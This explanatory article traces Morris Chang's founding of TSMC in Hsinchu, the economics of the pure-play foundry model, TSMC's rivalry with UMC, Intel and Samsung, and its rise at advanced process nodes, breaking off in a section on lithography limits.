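# Morris Chang, the Pure-Play Foundry Model and TSMC's Rise in Hsinchu

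## The founding of TSMC in Hsinchu, 1985 to 1987

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes computer chips that other companies design, and sells none of its own. Morris Chang, an engineer who had spent most of his career in Texas, founded it in Hsinchu, Taiwan, in 1987, with money from Taiwan's government and the Dutch electronics company Philips. Its customers now include Apple and Nvidia. *台灣電子業的發展與台積電*, a lecture on Taiwan's electronics industry by the economist Wu Tsong-min (吳聰敏, 2025), puts TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking revenue at 67.1% in the last quarter of 2024. Samsung came second with 8.1%. In 1987, there was little sign that TSMC would become so dominant. Its technology was years out of date, and most of the chipmakers Chang asked for money turned him down.

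### Chips and chip companies in 1985

A chip factory, or fab, builds many copies of the same circuit, layer by layer, on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, which is then cut into separate chips. Some of the chips don't work because a speck of dust landed on them or a furnace ran a few degrees off. The share that do work is called the yield. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so each working chip costs four times as much to make at a yield of 25% as at 100%.

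Engineers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, after a length. In the 1980s these lengths were in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). James points out in *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane* that the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, was a fairly reliable guide to the generation down to 0.25 micrometres. Today's names, such as 7nm (nanometres, or thousandths of a micrometre), no longer correspond to the size of any part of the chip.

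In 1985 nearly every chip company designed its chips and made them in its own fabs. Such a company is called an integrated device manufacturer, or IDM. Packaging and testing had already moved to separate plants, many of them in Asia, but design and fabrication stayed together, partly for technical reasons. *Semiconductor History being made in the 1980's* (Hutcheson, 2017) describes designers cutting circuit patterns by hand out of rubylith, a masking film, while holding the chip's logic in their heads. Designers who worked this way needed to be close to the fab, and design software was only starting to remove that need.

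The other reason was that a fabless company, one without its own fab, had no dependable way to get its chips made. Fab owners rented out spare capacity in slumps and dropped these customers when demand recovered, since their own chips earned more. Hutcheson adds that some copied a customer's design and sold it themselves. Meanwhile, the price of a leading fab had risen from under $10 million in the 1970s to just over $100 million by 1987, more than venture capitalists would pay. A pure-play foundry, which makes chips for other companies and never competes with them, would have solved the problem for designers who wanted to start a fabless company, but there were hardly any fabless companies yet to pay for its services.

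### Chang before Taiwan

Chang was born in Ningbo, China, in 1931 and moved to the United States at 18. He earned two degrees at MIT, failed the doctoral qualifying exam there, and went to work for the electronics firm Sylvania, where he taught himself transistor physics. In 1958 he joined Texas Instruments.

His first job there was a production line for a transistor that IBM had designed and wanted someone else to make in volume. The yield was practically zero. In an *Oral History Interview* recorded in 2007 by SEMI, the chip-equipment trade association, Chang said the process was in effect a recipe, and that he kept changing the temperature, the pressure and the impurities added to the germanium. He knew enough physics to guide these changes. The base, the middle layer of the transistor, had to be narrow for the device to amplify well at high frequencies, but if it was too narrow the device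 shorted. After three months the yield reached 25 to 30%. Chang described the IBM job as "really very simply foundry work" in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang at the Computer History Museum, *An Evening with Morris Chang* (2007), and said he had always liked it better than making standard parts.

Texas Instruments paid for Chang's doctorate at Stanford and then promoted him quickly, until he ran its whole semiconductor business, a post he held for six years. The company then moved him to its struggling consumer division, which made calculators and watches. When the division had not recovered after two and a half years, the company gave him a staff job. He felt he had been "put out to the pasture", and he resigned in 1983 after 25 years at the company.

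General Instrument, a smaller electronics company in New York, hired Chang as president in 1984. The company turned out to make its money by buying, improving and reselling businesses, and he lasted little more than a year. In 2007 he said leaving was his own decision, but in his autobiography, whose second volume came out in 2024, he wrote that the chief executive had asked him to go.

Accounts differ on how Chang came to move to Taiwan. According to Wu, Chang contacted K.T. Li, the minister who did most to steer Taiwan's technology policy, the day after he resigned from Texas Instruments, but Li did not respond. Jackson Hu, a former head of the Taiwanese chipmaker United Microelectronics (UMC), recalls in DIGITIMES that Li spent several years persuading Chang to come. Both accounts are probably partly true, since Chang also recalls an approach in 1982 that he had to decline. In August 1985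 he accepted the presidency of the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in Hsinchu, at a much lower salary. The premier wanted him to turn the institute's research into business for Taiwanese industry.

### What Hsinchu already had

ITRI was about twelve years old. The economics ministry had formed it from three older research institutes and made it a foundation outside the civil service, partly so that it could pay engineers more than civil-service wages. Its chip programme began with a group of officials and overseas engineers who had mostly known one another since university. Ding-Hua Hu, who directed the programme, told the interviewer for the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2012) that the best-known account of its origin, in which the group settled on chips over breakfast in a Taipei soy-milk shop, had twisted the history. Engineers from abroad had discussed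 integrated circuits at seminars in Taiwan since 1970. Pan Wen-yuan, an engineer at the American electronics company RCA, wrote the proposal in a hotel, and the first plan was only for a laboratory under the telecommunications authority, which had spare money in its budget.

The government approached 14 American companies for a licence and chose RCA. RCA's strength was CMOS, a type of circuit that uses little power and so suited the consumer goods that Taiwan exported. The licence cost $3.5 million, according to Jackson Hu. Taiwan Today reports that ITRI signed on 5 March 1976 and sent 19 engineers to RCA in April, with more to follow. The engineers brought home a 7.5-micrometre process, at a time when the leading American firms were using 3-micrometre processes.

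ITRI's demonstration fab opened in 1977 and did surprisingly well. Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) puts its yield above 70%, higher than RCA's, and credits a disciplined workforce. Business Next, a Taiwanese technology magazine, puts it at 81% but says this only matched RCA's. Robert Tsao, who helped plan production there and later ran UMC, was less impressed. In an interview for the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2012), he pointed out that the equipment was new and the target had been low, though he also thought the engineers were almost too good for factory work. The yield mattered later because it was the only hard evidence that Taiwan could be good at any part of the chip business.

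The government laid out the Hsinchu Science Park next to the institute, and it opened in 1980. Li had asked Frederick Terman, the Stanford engineer often called a father of Silicon Valley, how Taiwan might copy Silicon Valley. According to DQIndia's *Do you know TSMC, and its history?*, Terman advised drawing on the skilled Taiwanese already living in the United States. Recruiting Chang loosely followed this advice, although he had never lived in Taiwan.

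UMC, which ITRI had spun off in 1980 with public and private money, was one of the park's first tenants. As an IDM, it depended on sales of its own chips, which went into watches, musical cards and telephones. When America's telephone market opened up in 1983, Taiwan's phone exports jumped from 4 million to 24 million and UMC made a large profit. A year later, exports fell to 6 million. Tsao recalled that the company had almost nothing to make for nearly half a year.

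### Four days to write a plan

Chang writes in his autobiography that on his second day at ITRI, he found requests from three chip companies at the top of his predecessor's list. Each wanted a fab. The companies were very likely Quasel, Mosel and Vitelic, design houses started by overseas Chinese engineers. Three fabs would cost more than $100 million, which ITRI could hardly afford, though it had spent a decade preparing for this kind of demand.

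A few weeks later Li called Chang in. He told Chang that Taiwan wanted a real semiconductor industry and that, since Chang had run a large semiconductor business, he should start a company and report how much money it would take. Li gave him a week, then cut it to four days. Chang presented the result to the cabinet on 10 September 1985.

Chang arrived at the pure-play foundry model by considering Taiwan's weaknesses. He told SEMI that Taiwan had little or no strength in research, none in circuit design, little in sales and marketing, and almost no patents. After three decades of watching Intel, Texas Instruments and the Japanese companies compete, he did not believe a newcomer with those handicaps could survive against them. The only potential strength he saw was in manufacturing. He based this on ITRI's yields and on his experience at Texas Instruments, where the company's plant in Japan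 had achieved twice the yield of its plant in Texas.

A foundry suited this uneven set of capabilities. It needed no circuit designers, and its selling was simpler than an IDM's. The shortage of patents also mattered less, because most patent disputes at the time were over circuit designs, and the manufacturing process was the part least open to attack. Chang called the foundry the "least evil" choice, which fairly describes the reasoning, but that reasoning did not show that a foundry would make money.

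The plan had an obvious weakness. The big companies would send a foundry only products that were already losing money or work they had no room for, which they would take back once they had room. The plan would work only if a new class of customer appeared. Chang said in 2007 that he had not foreseen the rise of fabless companies and had "only hoped for it". He had some reason to hope, because at Texas Instruments and General Instrument he had known designers who wanted to leave and start companies but could not raise the money for a fab. While Chang was at General Instrument, an entrepreneur named Gordon Campbell had asked him for $50 million, then told him he no longer needed it because he could pay other companies to make his chips.

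Officials disagreed over the plan, and Chen Li-an, who headed the National Science Council, opposed it. Officials had reason to worry about the technology. Chang estimated that RCA's process was one generation behind when Taiwan bought it, and that ITRI had fallen another generation and a half behind by 1987. Wu puts the gap at about three years in 1985, with a risk that it would widen. Chang's estimate implies a larger gap, since two and a half generations would normally mean five years or more.

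### Who paid

The government would not fund the company alone, and Taiwanese investors would invest only if an established chipmaker did too. Chang approached Intel, Texas Instruments, Motorola, AMD, Sony and Panasonic, among others, but only Philips was willing to invest a significant sum. Chintay Shih, one of the engineers who had trained at RCA, joined Chang in the 1986 negotiations, according to the IT History Society's *Chintay Shih*.

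Philips took about 27.5% of the shares and an option to buy more. The option would occupy Chang for years. According to SemiWiki, a chip-industry site, Philips provided cash as well as manufacturing technology and patents, which were valuable to a firm with almost no patents of its own. Philips's reasons for agreeing are less clear. It had owned plants in Taiwan since the 1960s, and Chang thought it mainly wanted the government's goodwill so that it could expand them. Hutcheson instead says Philips was looking for a way to stop building its own fabs. Philips also had a role in management, though accounts differ on how large it was. SemiWiki says Philips installed the first chief executive, James Dykes, but Chang says he hired Dykes himself.

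The government's development fund took 48.3%. The remaining quarter came from about a dozen Taiwanese investors, most of them reluctant. James writes that the government pressured them to invest. Wang Yung-ching, who ran the plastics and chemicals group Formosa Plastics and was the island's most famous industrialist, asked Chang how much technology there could be in contract work of this kind. His company eventually took 5% for $7.25 million, far less than the $1.9 billion it put into a petrochemical complex in Texas in 1990.

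The percentages agree from one account to the next. The sums do not.

| Account | Capital | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| Hutcheson | NT$1.38 billion | Paid in at the founding |
| James | $48 million, then $29 million and $205 million in 1988 | First round, then two later rounds, $282 million in all |
| Wu Tsong-min | $145 million (NT$5.8 billion) | Total share capital |
| Chang at the Computer History Museum | $220 million | Total raised |

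Timing and exchange rates seem to explain much of the disagreement. NT$1.38 billion and $48 million are the same amount at the late 1987 rate, so the company probably had that much when it started, with perhaps $13 million of it from Philips. Wu's $145 million is NT$5.8 billion converted at the 1985 rate of 40 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar. By 1989 the rate was about 26, which makes the same sum worth roughly $220 million. The two figures for Philips's payment differ in a similar way. The $40 million in Chang's autobiography is 27.6% of $145 million, while SemiWiki's $58 million is the same share of about $211 million. James's $282 million is too high to explain this way and may include money beyond the original pledge.

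Hutcheson dates the founding to 21 February 1987. The private shareholders did not sign their subscriptions until April.

### Whose idea it was

Chang has not claimed full credit for inventing the foundry, though others often give it to him. In the SEMI interview he said that he had read Carver Mead, a Caltech professor who argued in the late 1970s that chip design could be separated from manufacturing. Chang said that Mead did not call for a pure-play foundry, but that his argument led to one. Wu Kun-ju (2014), in *半導體產業晶圓製造專業化的起源*, a thesis on the origins of specialised chipmaking, lists Mead's work first among the reasons for TSMC's choice of model, and Jackson Hu directly credits Mead with the idea. There was also a working example in MOSIS, an American service that from 1981 collected chip designs from university students and had them made together in batches.

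Tsao goes further and accuses Chang of taking the plan from him. He told the Computer History Museum that in 1984 the economics minister asked him to expand UMC roughly tenfold. After the recent telephone bust, Tsao did not want a bigger fab to depend on UMC's own products. He said that a fab, like a hotel, lost money unless it was about 60% full. He proposed investing in a number of design houses and making their chips in a specialised factory, so that a slump in one product would not leave it empty. Li told him to consult Chang, so Tsao flew to New York and had dinner with him, but nothing happened. Tsao says he later saw a letter in which Chang told Li that the scheme was unworkable and that only memory chips had a future in Taiwan. Chang then proposed a foundry after he arrived in Taiwan.

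Chang replied, according to Business Next, that he had had the idea since his days at Texas Instruments and had offered it to both that company and Intel. He told SEMI, however, that the idea "gelled" during the few days Li gave him in 1985. The two accounts could both be true if he had long been inclined toward the idea but made it a plan only under pressure. Even so, Tsao's proposal, which Chang had read a year earlier, may have helped.

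Under Tsao's plan, the factory would have served design houses that UMC had invested in, while Chang's was to take orders from anyone. Tsao complains that, in practice, TSMC did not take orders from UMC. He also conceded that UMC's competitors would not give it their designs, because it sold chips itself. His solution was to have a separate company do the manufacturing while UMC kept the design work, which is close to what the government did. According to Ding-Hua Hu, as reported by Business Next, officials seriously considered UMC's proposal but preferred to start afresh, partly because converting an IDM would be harder and partly because they did not want UMC to become a monopoly.

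Tsao has a good case that he was the first to propose a foundry plan to the Taiwanese government, though the only evidence for the letter is his word. Chang added the rule that the company would have no products of its own and no favoured customers, and he had a reputation that could attract a foreign partner. He chaired UMC as well as TSMC until 1991, when Tsao and other directors asked him to step down, and this probably strained relations between the two men. They avoided each other for years. Focus Taiwan reported that when they shook hands in December 2020, it was their first appearance together in two decades.

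### How far TSMC was a state project

The government's support for TSMC went further than its 48.3% stake suggests. TSMC began in a fab leased from ITRI, with processes ITRI had developed and staff who had worked there. One of them, Y.P. Chin, left ITRI for TSMC in 1987 and is now its co-chief operating officer, according to *TSMC's co-COO left ITRI in 1987 for a startup foundry* (Chen, 2026). Tsao says the plant had taken five years and $100 million to build and came with 500 to 600 trained staff. He puts the rent at $2 million, apparently a year, and counts a $7 million subsidy that covered the first three and a half years. Tsao was a competitor with a grievance, so his figures need some caution, but James and Hutcheson both confirm the lease. If Tsao is even roughly right about the cost, the plant was worth more than the $70 million or so the government pledged in cash.

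The state was also less unified than this account implies. Officials fought over the plan, and their own rules had hindered the programme it grew from. In the 1970s the RCA contract required ITRI to buy the same machines that RCA used, while Taiwanese law required open bidding. Tsao got round the law by buying through a government trading office in New York, and investigators pursued him for almost a year. Philips also supplied money and patents that no ministry could have provided.

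Comparing TSMC with UMC gives a rough test of how much state backing explains TSMC's success. UMC also came out of ITRI, seven years earlier, with engineers from the same RCA programme. Yet by early 2024, Jackson Hu notes, TSMC's market value was more than 30 times UMC's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to UMC, because the government treated the two companies differently. UMC gave up 15% of its stock in return for its technology, according to Tsao, and then had to compete for orders with ITRI's first demonstration fab, which the institute had kept running.

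## How the pure-play foundry model works

UMC also differed from TSMC in selling chips of its own. This gave it, like any IDM with spare capacity, a reason to copy an outside designer's work or fill that designer's order last.

According to Chang's autobiography, his boss at Texas Instruments ordered him to put the company's own products first when capacity was short. Chang refused and divided the capacity fairly between internal and outside customers. He writes that when other companies sued Texas Instruments for favouring itself, it won only because he had disobeyed.

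### The promise not to compete

TSMC had no chips of its own to sell, so it had nothing to gain by copying a customer's design and no orders of its own to put first. A contract can forbid copying and reserve capacity, but a designer on another continent can't easily check what happens inside a fab. James Dykes, TSMC's first chief executive, told the San Francisco investment bank Montgomery Securities on 28 January 1988 that under the company's charter "we can have no designs or products of our own" (McLellan, 2018, *TSMC 30 Years Ago Today*). When the company polled customers, the most common response was "My foundry should be my partner, not my competitor."

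TSMC's promise not to compete with its customers was easy to believe in 1988, because the company could not have designed a competitive chip. Later, its success made the promise credible, because competing with one customer would have frightened all the others.

Foundries and their customers could still disagree over how to run a fab. In Acquired's *TSMC Founder Morris Chang* (2025), a podcast interview, Chang recalled that while he was at General Instrument, the young chip company Atmel asked it to make wafers. Atmel and General Instrument's own manager each wanted the fab run their way. Chang concluded that every foundry customer wants this, but a fab can run only one way. At TSMC, he therefore judged fab managers by how many complaints their customers made. He told the Computer History Museum that TSMC did not even calculate a separate profit for each fab.

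### What a wafer costs

The promise gave designers a reason to choose TSMC over an IDM. TSMC needed high volume to make money, for two reasons.

One is the learning curve, the tendency of costs to fall as a manufacturer gains experience. In its usual form,

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

where C(n) is the cost of the nth unit and b measures how fast costs fall. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is about 0.32, that is 0.8, so each doubling of total output cuts unit cost by 20%. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the thousandth about $11.

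Chang learned this at Texas Instruments around 1970 from Bruce Henderson, founder of the Boston Consulting Group. Henderson's colleague Bill Bain worked with Chang on the company's costs and prices about three days a week for some two years. Chang then cut the price of integrated circuits every quarter, even when customers had not asked for it. The lower prices were meant to bring more orders, and the extra output to reduce costs before competitors could catch up. Chang told SEMI that some people thought this foolish, but that the company's market share kept growing until its integrated circuit business was the largest and most profitable in the world. He also credited new products, so the growth is not clear evidence for the theory.

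A foundry can accumulate experience from all its customers' orders. Wafers made with the same process go through much the same steps regardless of who designed the chips, so engineers who fix a fault on one customer's order usually lower the cost of the next order. This was an argument against building a separate fab for each of the three companies that had asked ITRI for one in 1985. With a learning exponent b of 0.32, a shared fab that had made three times as many wafers as each small fab would have unit costs about 30% lower.

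The other reason is the price of the fab, which the owner has to pay whether or not the machines are busy. Suppose a fab costs $1 billion and the owner writes it off evenly over five years, or $200 million a year. When full, it makes 30,000 wafers a month, or 360,000 a year, so the write-off comes to about $556 a wafer. When the fab is half full, it comes to $1,111. If materials and other running costs add $600 a wafer and customers pay $1,500, the full fab makes $344 on each wafer and the half-full one loses $211. The fab breaks even at about 62% full. Tsao's warning that a fab, like a hotel, loses money when it is too empty follows from the same arithmetic.

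Fab costs have since grown. Dempsey (2010) reports in *The player* that TSMC's Fab 15, then under construction, would cost about NT$300 billion, or nearly $10 billion. Even large IDMs struggled to fill such expensive fabs with their own chips. Chang told Dempsey that Texas Instruments held on to manufacturing for a long time, then found that it could perhaps afford to develop new processes but could not price the resulting chips competitively.

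After five years the example fab is fully written off, and the $556 charge disappears. A foundry can profit from this for decades if it finds customers who don't need the latest process, such as makers of camera sensors and car parts. The podcast Acquired contrasts this with Intel's habit of refitting old fabs for its newest chips, which gets more value from the building but gives up the cheap old capacity.

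### Keeping the fab full

How busy an IDM's fab is depends on demand for the company's own chips, as UMC found when telephone exports collapsed. A foundry can spread that risk across many customers. Suppose it has 25 customers of equal size, and each one's orders typically swing by 40% around the average. If the swings are unrelated, many cancel out, and total orders typically swing by only 8% (40% divided by the square root of 25).

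In practice, customers' orders are correlated, because a recession hits most of them at once. If the correlation between any two customers' orders is 0.25, the total swings by about 21%, and adding more customers barely reduces the swing. Chang recalled that the chip industry's sales fell by 30% in 2001 and TSMC's by about 25%. TSMC stayed profitable that year, but pooling customers' orders did little to protect it from the fall in demand. Pooling gives more protection when one product fails or one customer loses sales to another, since the winner may also be a TSMC customer.

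### Waiting for customers

In 1988 the pure-play foundry model was still mostly theoretical. TSMC could make 10,000 six-inch wafers a month and was about to start building a second fab for $220 million. According to McLellan, investors asked Dykes who needed so much capacity. Dykes listed five kinds of customer, including start-ups without fabs, but few such start-ups existed.

TSMC's first customers were small Taiwanese design companies. According to Chang's autobiography, Intel visited unexpectedly in late 1987. It wanted another company to make some of its older products to free its own lines for newer ones. Intel gave TSMC a trial run to check its yields, then required a formal system of quality control, preventive maintenance and statistical process monitoring before it would place orders. Motorola, Texas Instruments and Philips followed.

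Intel's approval made TSMC easier to trust, and Chang said the big IDMs taught it how to control quality. Their orders were less useful as a business because they were mostly leftovers, as he had expected, and came and went with the IDMs' own needs. Chang described TSMC's first four years as "touch and go", and the company lost money in 1987 and 1990.

Chang told SEMI that the few fabless companies that existed were mostly still using Japanese manufacturers, because TSMC had not yet proved its technology or earned their trust. Those manufacturers sold their own chips, but designers would risk dealing with a competitor that was better at making chips. TSMC's promise not to compete with its customers was not yet enough to win them over.

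From 1991 the number of fabless companies grew rapidly, and TSMC grew with them. Its revenue passed $1 billion in 1995, and by 2000, according to Chang's autobiography, fabless companies provided 60% of it. Chang has said that these companies would not have started without TSMC. That is too strong for the earliest of them, since Gordon Campbell's company was already paying others to make its chips, and design software had made it possible to separate design from manufacturing. But hundreds more probably could not have started if they had depended on factory capacity that its owners might take back.

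The objection that there was no market was therefore right for about four years. Chang's account of how much he foresaw has changed. In 2007 he said he had only hoped for fabless companies, but in 2025 he told Acquired, "I saw it coming." The losses are more consistent with his 2007 account.

### Nvidia and the case against shared fabs

Around 1997, Chang received a letter in Hsinchu from Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia, a four-year-old company that designed graphics chips for games. Huang had approached TSMC's office in San Jose and got no answer. This irritated Chang, who had told his salespeople never to neglect a customer for being small. Chang was flying to California the next week, so he telephoned Huang. Huang answered over the noise of an argument, told everyone to be quiet, and agreed to a visit.

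Chang recalls that Huang was frank about Nvidia's money troubles, but said the chip he wanted made would save the company and turn it into a major TSMC customer. Chang thought this was bold, since a major customer had to bring in at least $50 million a year. Huang said at the Computer History Museum that Nvidia's revenue for all of 1997 was $27 million. Revenue then grew about fivefold in a year. Within two or three years Nvidia was one of TSMC's five largest customers, and by 2007 it had bought more than $6 billion of wafers.

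Chang used Nvidia as an example to explain why he had refused to build fabs jointly with customers, as some rival foundries did in the 1990s. Under these arrangements, a customer might pay for 15 or 20% of a fab and receive the same share of its output. A 20% share of a fab that makes 30,000 wafers a month is 6,000 wafers. If a customer using all 6,000 grows fivefold, it needs the fab's entire output, but the other owners have a claim on the remaining 24,000. A partner whose sales shrink has paid for capacity it can't use.

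Chang conceded that a fast-growing partner would not have to be strictly limited to its share, but he preferred to keep all the capacity in one pool and move it from shrinking customers to growing ones. TSMC also kept its processes as similar as possible from fab to fab, which Huang said let Nvidia increase production in several fabs at once. Nvidia is an unusually good example for Chang's argument because few customers grow fivefold in a year, though no one could be sure in advance which ones would.

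Full ownership exposed TSMC to the risk of building a fab for orders that might never come. Capacity was short for most of the 1990s, so customers had reason to ask for more than they needed. TSMC began asking for deposits, and Chang told his salespeople to warn customers that TSMC would confiscate the money if they did not take their wafers. When the dot-com crash came, TSMC let customers delay their orders instead. Chang says every customer eventually used up its deposit.

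### Dependence and price

TSMC removed one reason for customers to distrust it by promising not to compete with them, but they had other reasons as it grew. A chip designed for one foundry's process can't move to another's without more design work. Tesla is using two foundries for its AI5 chip, and *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) describes Samsung finishing the design of its own version. Most companies can't justify doing that work twice. Those that rely on TSMC alone suffer when it lacks capacity or when something goes wrong there, as Nvidia did before its 2009 dispute with the company. Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung (Lee, 2026, *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*).

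Concentrating orders at one foundry makes customers dependent on it, but also lowers its costs as it gains production experience faster, and helps it afford the next fab. Customers are often said to benefit from this, but the charter does not oblige TSMC to pass the savings on. Chang told the podcast Acquired that TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the wafers, was about 45% in 2010 and still slightly below 50% when he retired in 2018. The podcast's hosts put it at 55 to 57% by early 2025, and Chang attributed this later rise partly to TSMC's lead in technology.

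The hosts noted that many of TSMC's customers have gross margins of 70 to 80%, so they can afford to pay. That weakens the complaint, but it also means TSMC has room to charge more. When asked how the two sides should divide the profit, Chang said that a supplier tries to find a middle ground, and that each chief executive puts it in a different place. Customers' best protection is a second foundry that can make the same chips about as well.

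### Rival foundries

Other companies soon copied the model. In January 1988, Dykes named Chartered Semiconductor in Singapore as an imitator. UMC became a pure-play foundry in the 1990s and spun off its design teams, one of which became the phone-chip company MediaTek. This removed the conflict that Tsao had recognised a decade earlier, but by then TSMC had the larger volume and the longer record with customers.

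In 1999 IBM asked TSMC to develop the next process jointly. Qualcomm, a large customer, had been moving its orders from IBM to TSMC, so Chang had guessed that IBM's chip business was in trouble. He declined, fearing that TSMC would send its engineers to IBM and lose the ability to develop processes itself. UMC accepted and, according to Chang, seriously regretted it.

Chang told SEMI in 2007 that, by an analyst's count two years earlier, TSMC had earned 110% of all the profit pure-play foundries had ever made, which means the others had collectively lost money. Chang was repeating the figure second-hand and had an interest in it, but if it is even roughly right, having no products of its own was far from enough to make a foundry profitable.

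Intel and Samsung, by contrast, make chips for outside customers while still selling their own. *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* (LaPedus, 2026) reports that Intel's foundry division had sales of $5.8 billion and an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Only $293 million of the sales, or 5%, came from external customers, up from $22 million a year earlier. The division had lost $28 billion since the start of 2024. In the third quarter its sales rose to $6.7 billion, and *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that its loss narrowed to $1.9 billion.

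On 18 November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for 18A, its most advanced process in production. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the customer, which Tan did not name, will use a newer version, 18A-P. In the summer, an analyst quoted by LaPedus believed that Intel had already won work from Apple, AMD, Nvidia and several others. Tan's announcement suggests that these companies had not yet signed for 18A, or were paying Intel only for packaging, the assembly of finished chips.

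Intel's own products keep its fabs busy, so it does not have to search for orders as TSMC did early on, but it still faces the old IDM problem of deciding whose orders come first. Blackwood (2026), in *Intel's Q3'26 financial results*, reports Tan's view that the immediate priority was to make more of Intel's own Xeon server processors, which were in short supply. An outside customer could reasonably ask whether its wafers would have to wait.

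Some Intel Foundry customers may want a guarantee of future capacity. *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026) reports that they are considering prepayments or buying shares in Intel to secure it, though Intel says it does not need the money. Prepayments would resemble the deposits TSMC took in the 1990s. If the shares came with a fixed portion of Intel's output, the customers would face the problem Chang described with jointly owned fabs.

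Chang attributes Intel's difficulty as a foundry more to how it treats customers than to conflict of interest. When Apple was choosing a supplier in early 2011, Tim Cook, who became its chief executive later that year, told him that Intel "just does not know how to be a foundry". When the podcast Acquired suggested that this was because Intel competed with its customers, Chang disagreed. He thought Cook meant that foundry customers ask for many things, some of them irrational, and that Intel had never learned to respond to each request courteously. If he is right, Intel could fix the problem and still make its own chips, but it would have to change habits it formed when customers had no other supplier.

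Samsung can use profits from its other businesses to support a weak foundry for years, which few pure-play rivals could do. Zhao Ying (赵颖), in *三星已完成特斯拉AI5芯片流片，即将进入大规模量产准备阶段*, a July 2026 article on the Tesla chip, puts Samsung's second-quarter operating profit from memory chips at about 84 trillion won. The non-memory chip business, which includes the foundry, was expected to lose about 600 billion won.

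Samsung's most important outside order is a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla in Taylor, Texas (Farooqui, 2026, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*). Tesla does not sell phones or memory chips, so it has less reason than Apple to worry about Samsung as a competitor. Even so, it has split the AI5 chip between Samsung and TSMC, with volume production due in mid-2027.

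Samsung's more immediate difficulty is yield. The analyst quoted by LaPedus estimated in the summer of 2026 that 50 to 60% of the chips from Samsung's 2nm process worked, compared with 85% for Intel's 18A and 90% for TSMC's 2nm process. Yields depend on the size and design of the chip, so comparisons between companies are rough. But if a wafer cost the same at Samsung and TSMC, a working chip would cost about 64% more at a yield of 55% than at 90%. Samsung would have to absorb that difference or persuade customers to pay it to have a second supplier.

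## How TSMC passed Intel and Samsung at 7nm and 5nm

TSMC's lead in manufacturing is fairly recent. In 2009 it was struggling with yields at 40nm, and Intel was ahead of every foundry. By the end of 2020, TSMC was selling chips with more transistors per square millimetre than Intel or Samsung could make in volume. It had started spending heavily a decade earlier, before it had the orders to justify it.

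### Spending ahead of demand

When Chang returned as chief executive in 2009, he fixed research spending at 8% of revenue, recession or not, so that the research director no longer had to argue for his budget every year. He told Acquired that Texas Instruments had repeatedly refused to let him raise its research spending from 4.8% to 5.5% of revenue. TSMC's *2013 Business Overview* shows research spending of about 7% of revenue in 2010 and close to 8% in each of the next three years, which fits his account of the 8% policy.

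Capital expenditure, the money spent on fabs and equipment, grew faster. TSMC spent $1.89 billion in 2008 and $2.67 billion in 2009, according to StatementDog's transcript of a results call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2009 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In 2010 it spent almost $6 billion, mostly because Chang's researchers had told him that the next generation, 28nm, would be a "sweet spot". Some directors disliked the plan so much that they demanded to speak to him before the board met. Chang recalls that he could not persuade them, and asked them to let him go ahead because he was responsible for running the company.

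TSMC's 28nm wafer shipments grew thirtyfold in 2012, according to its *2012 Business Overview*. They nearly tripled in 2013, when TSMC said it had more than 80% of the 28nm market it served. Most of the demand came from smartphones. TSMC told shareholders that it had started investing when it saw signs of a boom in mobile devices, but Chang told Acquired that he had not foreseen how big the smartphone market would become.

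### The Apple contract

Samsung had made the iPhone's processors since 2007 while selling phones that competed with it. Fortune's *How TSMC convinced Apple it would be a trustworthy partner* (2023) describes Apple's search for a manufacturer it could trust to replace Samsung. Terry Gou, whose company Foxconn assembles iPhones, suggested that Apple and TSMC talk. Gou is a second cousin of Chang's wife, and in late 2010 he brought Jeff Williams, later Apple's chief operating officer, to dinner at Chang's home.

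Williams offered TSMC a gross margin of 40%. TSMC was already making 45%, so Chang let the remark pass. Apple also wanted 20nm chips, which Chang considered a detour. TSMC had planned to go straight from 28nm to 16nm and did not have enough researchers to develop 20nm and 16nm at once.

Chang agreed to it, but offered to supply only half the volume Apple wanted. C.C. Wei, who ran business development, took the offer to Apple's purchasing staff, who told him he must be crazy. Williams was calmer, but suggested that TSMC pay for more capacity by cancelling its dividend. Chang refused and chose to borrow billions of dollars instead, because about a third of the shareholders cared a great deal about the dividend. In February 2011, Williams asked for a two-month pause in the talks because Intel had approached Tim Cook. Chang visited Apple in March, and Cook reassured him that Intel was no threat.

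Williams later said that TSMC invested $9 billion and had 6,000 people working around the clock to get the fab in Tainan running in 11 months, according to the Taipei Times (2017). Chang remembers the investment as "tens of billions". The Taipei Times (2015) gives TSMC's total capital expenditure for 2014 as $9.52 billion, so Chang's figure must cover several years of spending if it is right.

The detour gave Samsung a chance to get ahead. Samsung had lost the 20nm order, so it went directly to the next generation, which it called 14nm, and got there about half a year before TSMC's 16nm. TSMC had told shareholders that it had "captured the vast portion" of products at this generation, but Apple placed its first orders with Samsung. Chang was shocked, because he had counted on converting 80 to 90% of the 20nm equipment to make 16nm chips for Apple. Williams flew to Hsinchu and promised that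 Apple would buy from TSMC as soon as the 16nm process was ready. Samsung and TSMC split production of the processor for the 2015 iPhone 6s, and Chang says TSMC made most of Apple's chips at that generation. By 2017 TSMC was Apple's only supplier of new iPhone processors.

### Printing features narrower than the light allows

By 20nm, chipmakers were pushing against a limit in lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on a wafer with light. ASML, the Dutch company that supplies most of the advanced machines, gives the limit as

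CD = k × λ / NA

where CD is the width of the smallest printable feature and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how widely the lens gathers light. The factor k depends on the manufacturing process and can't go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

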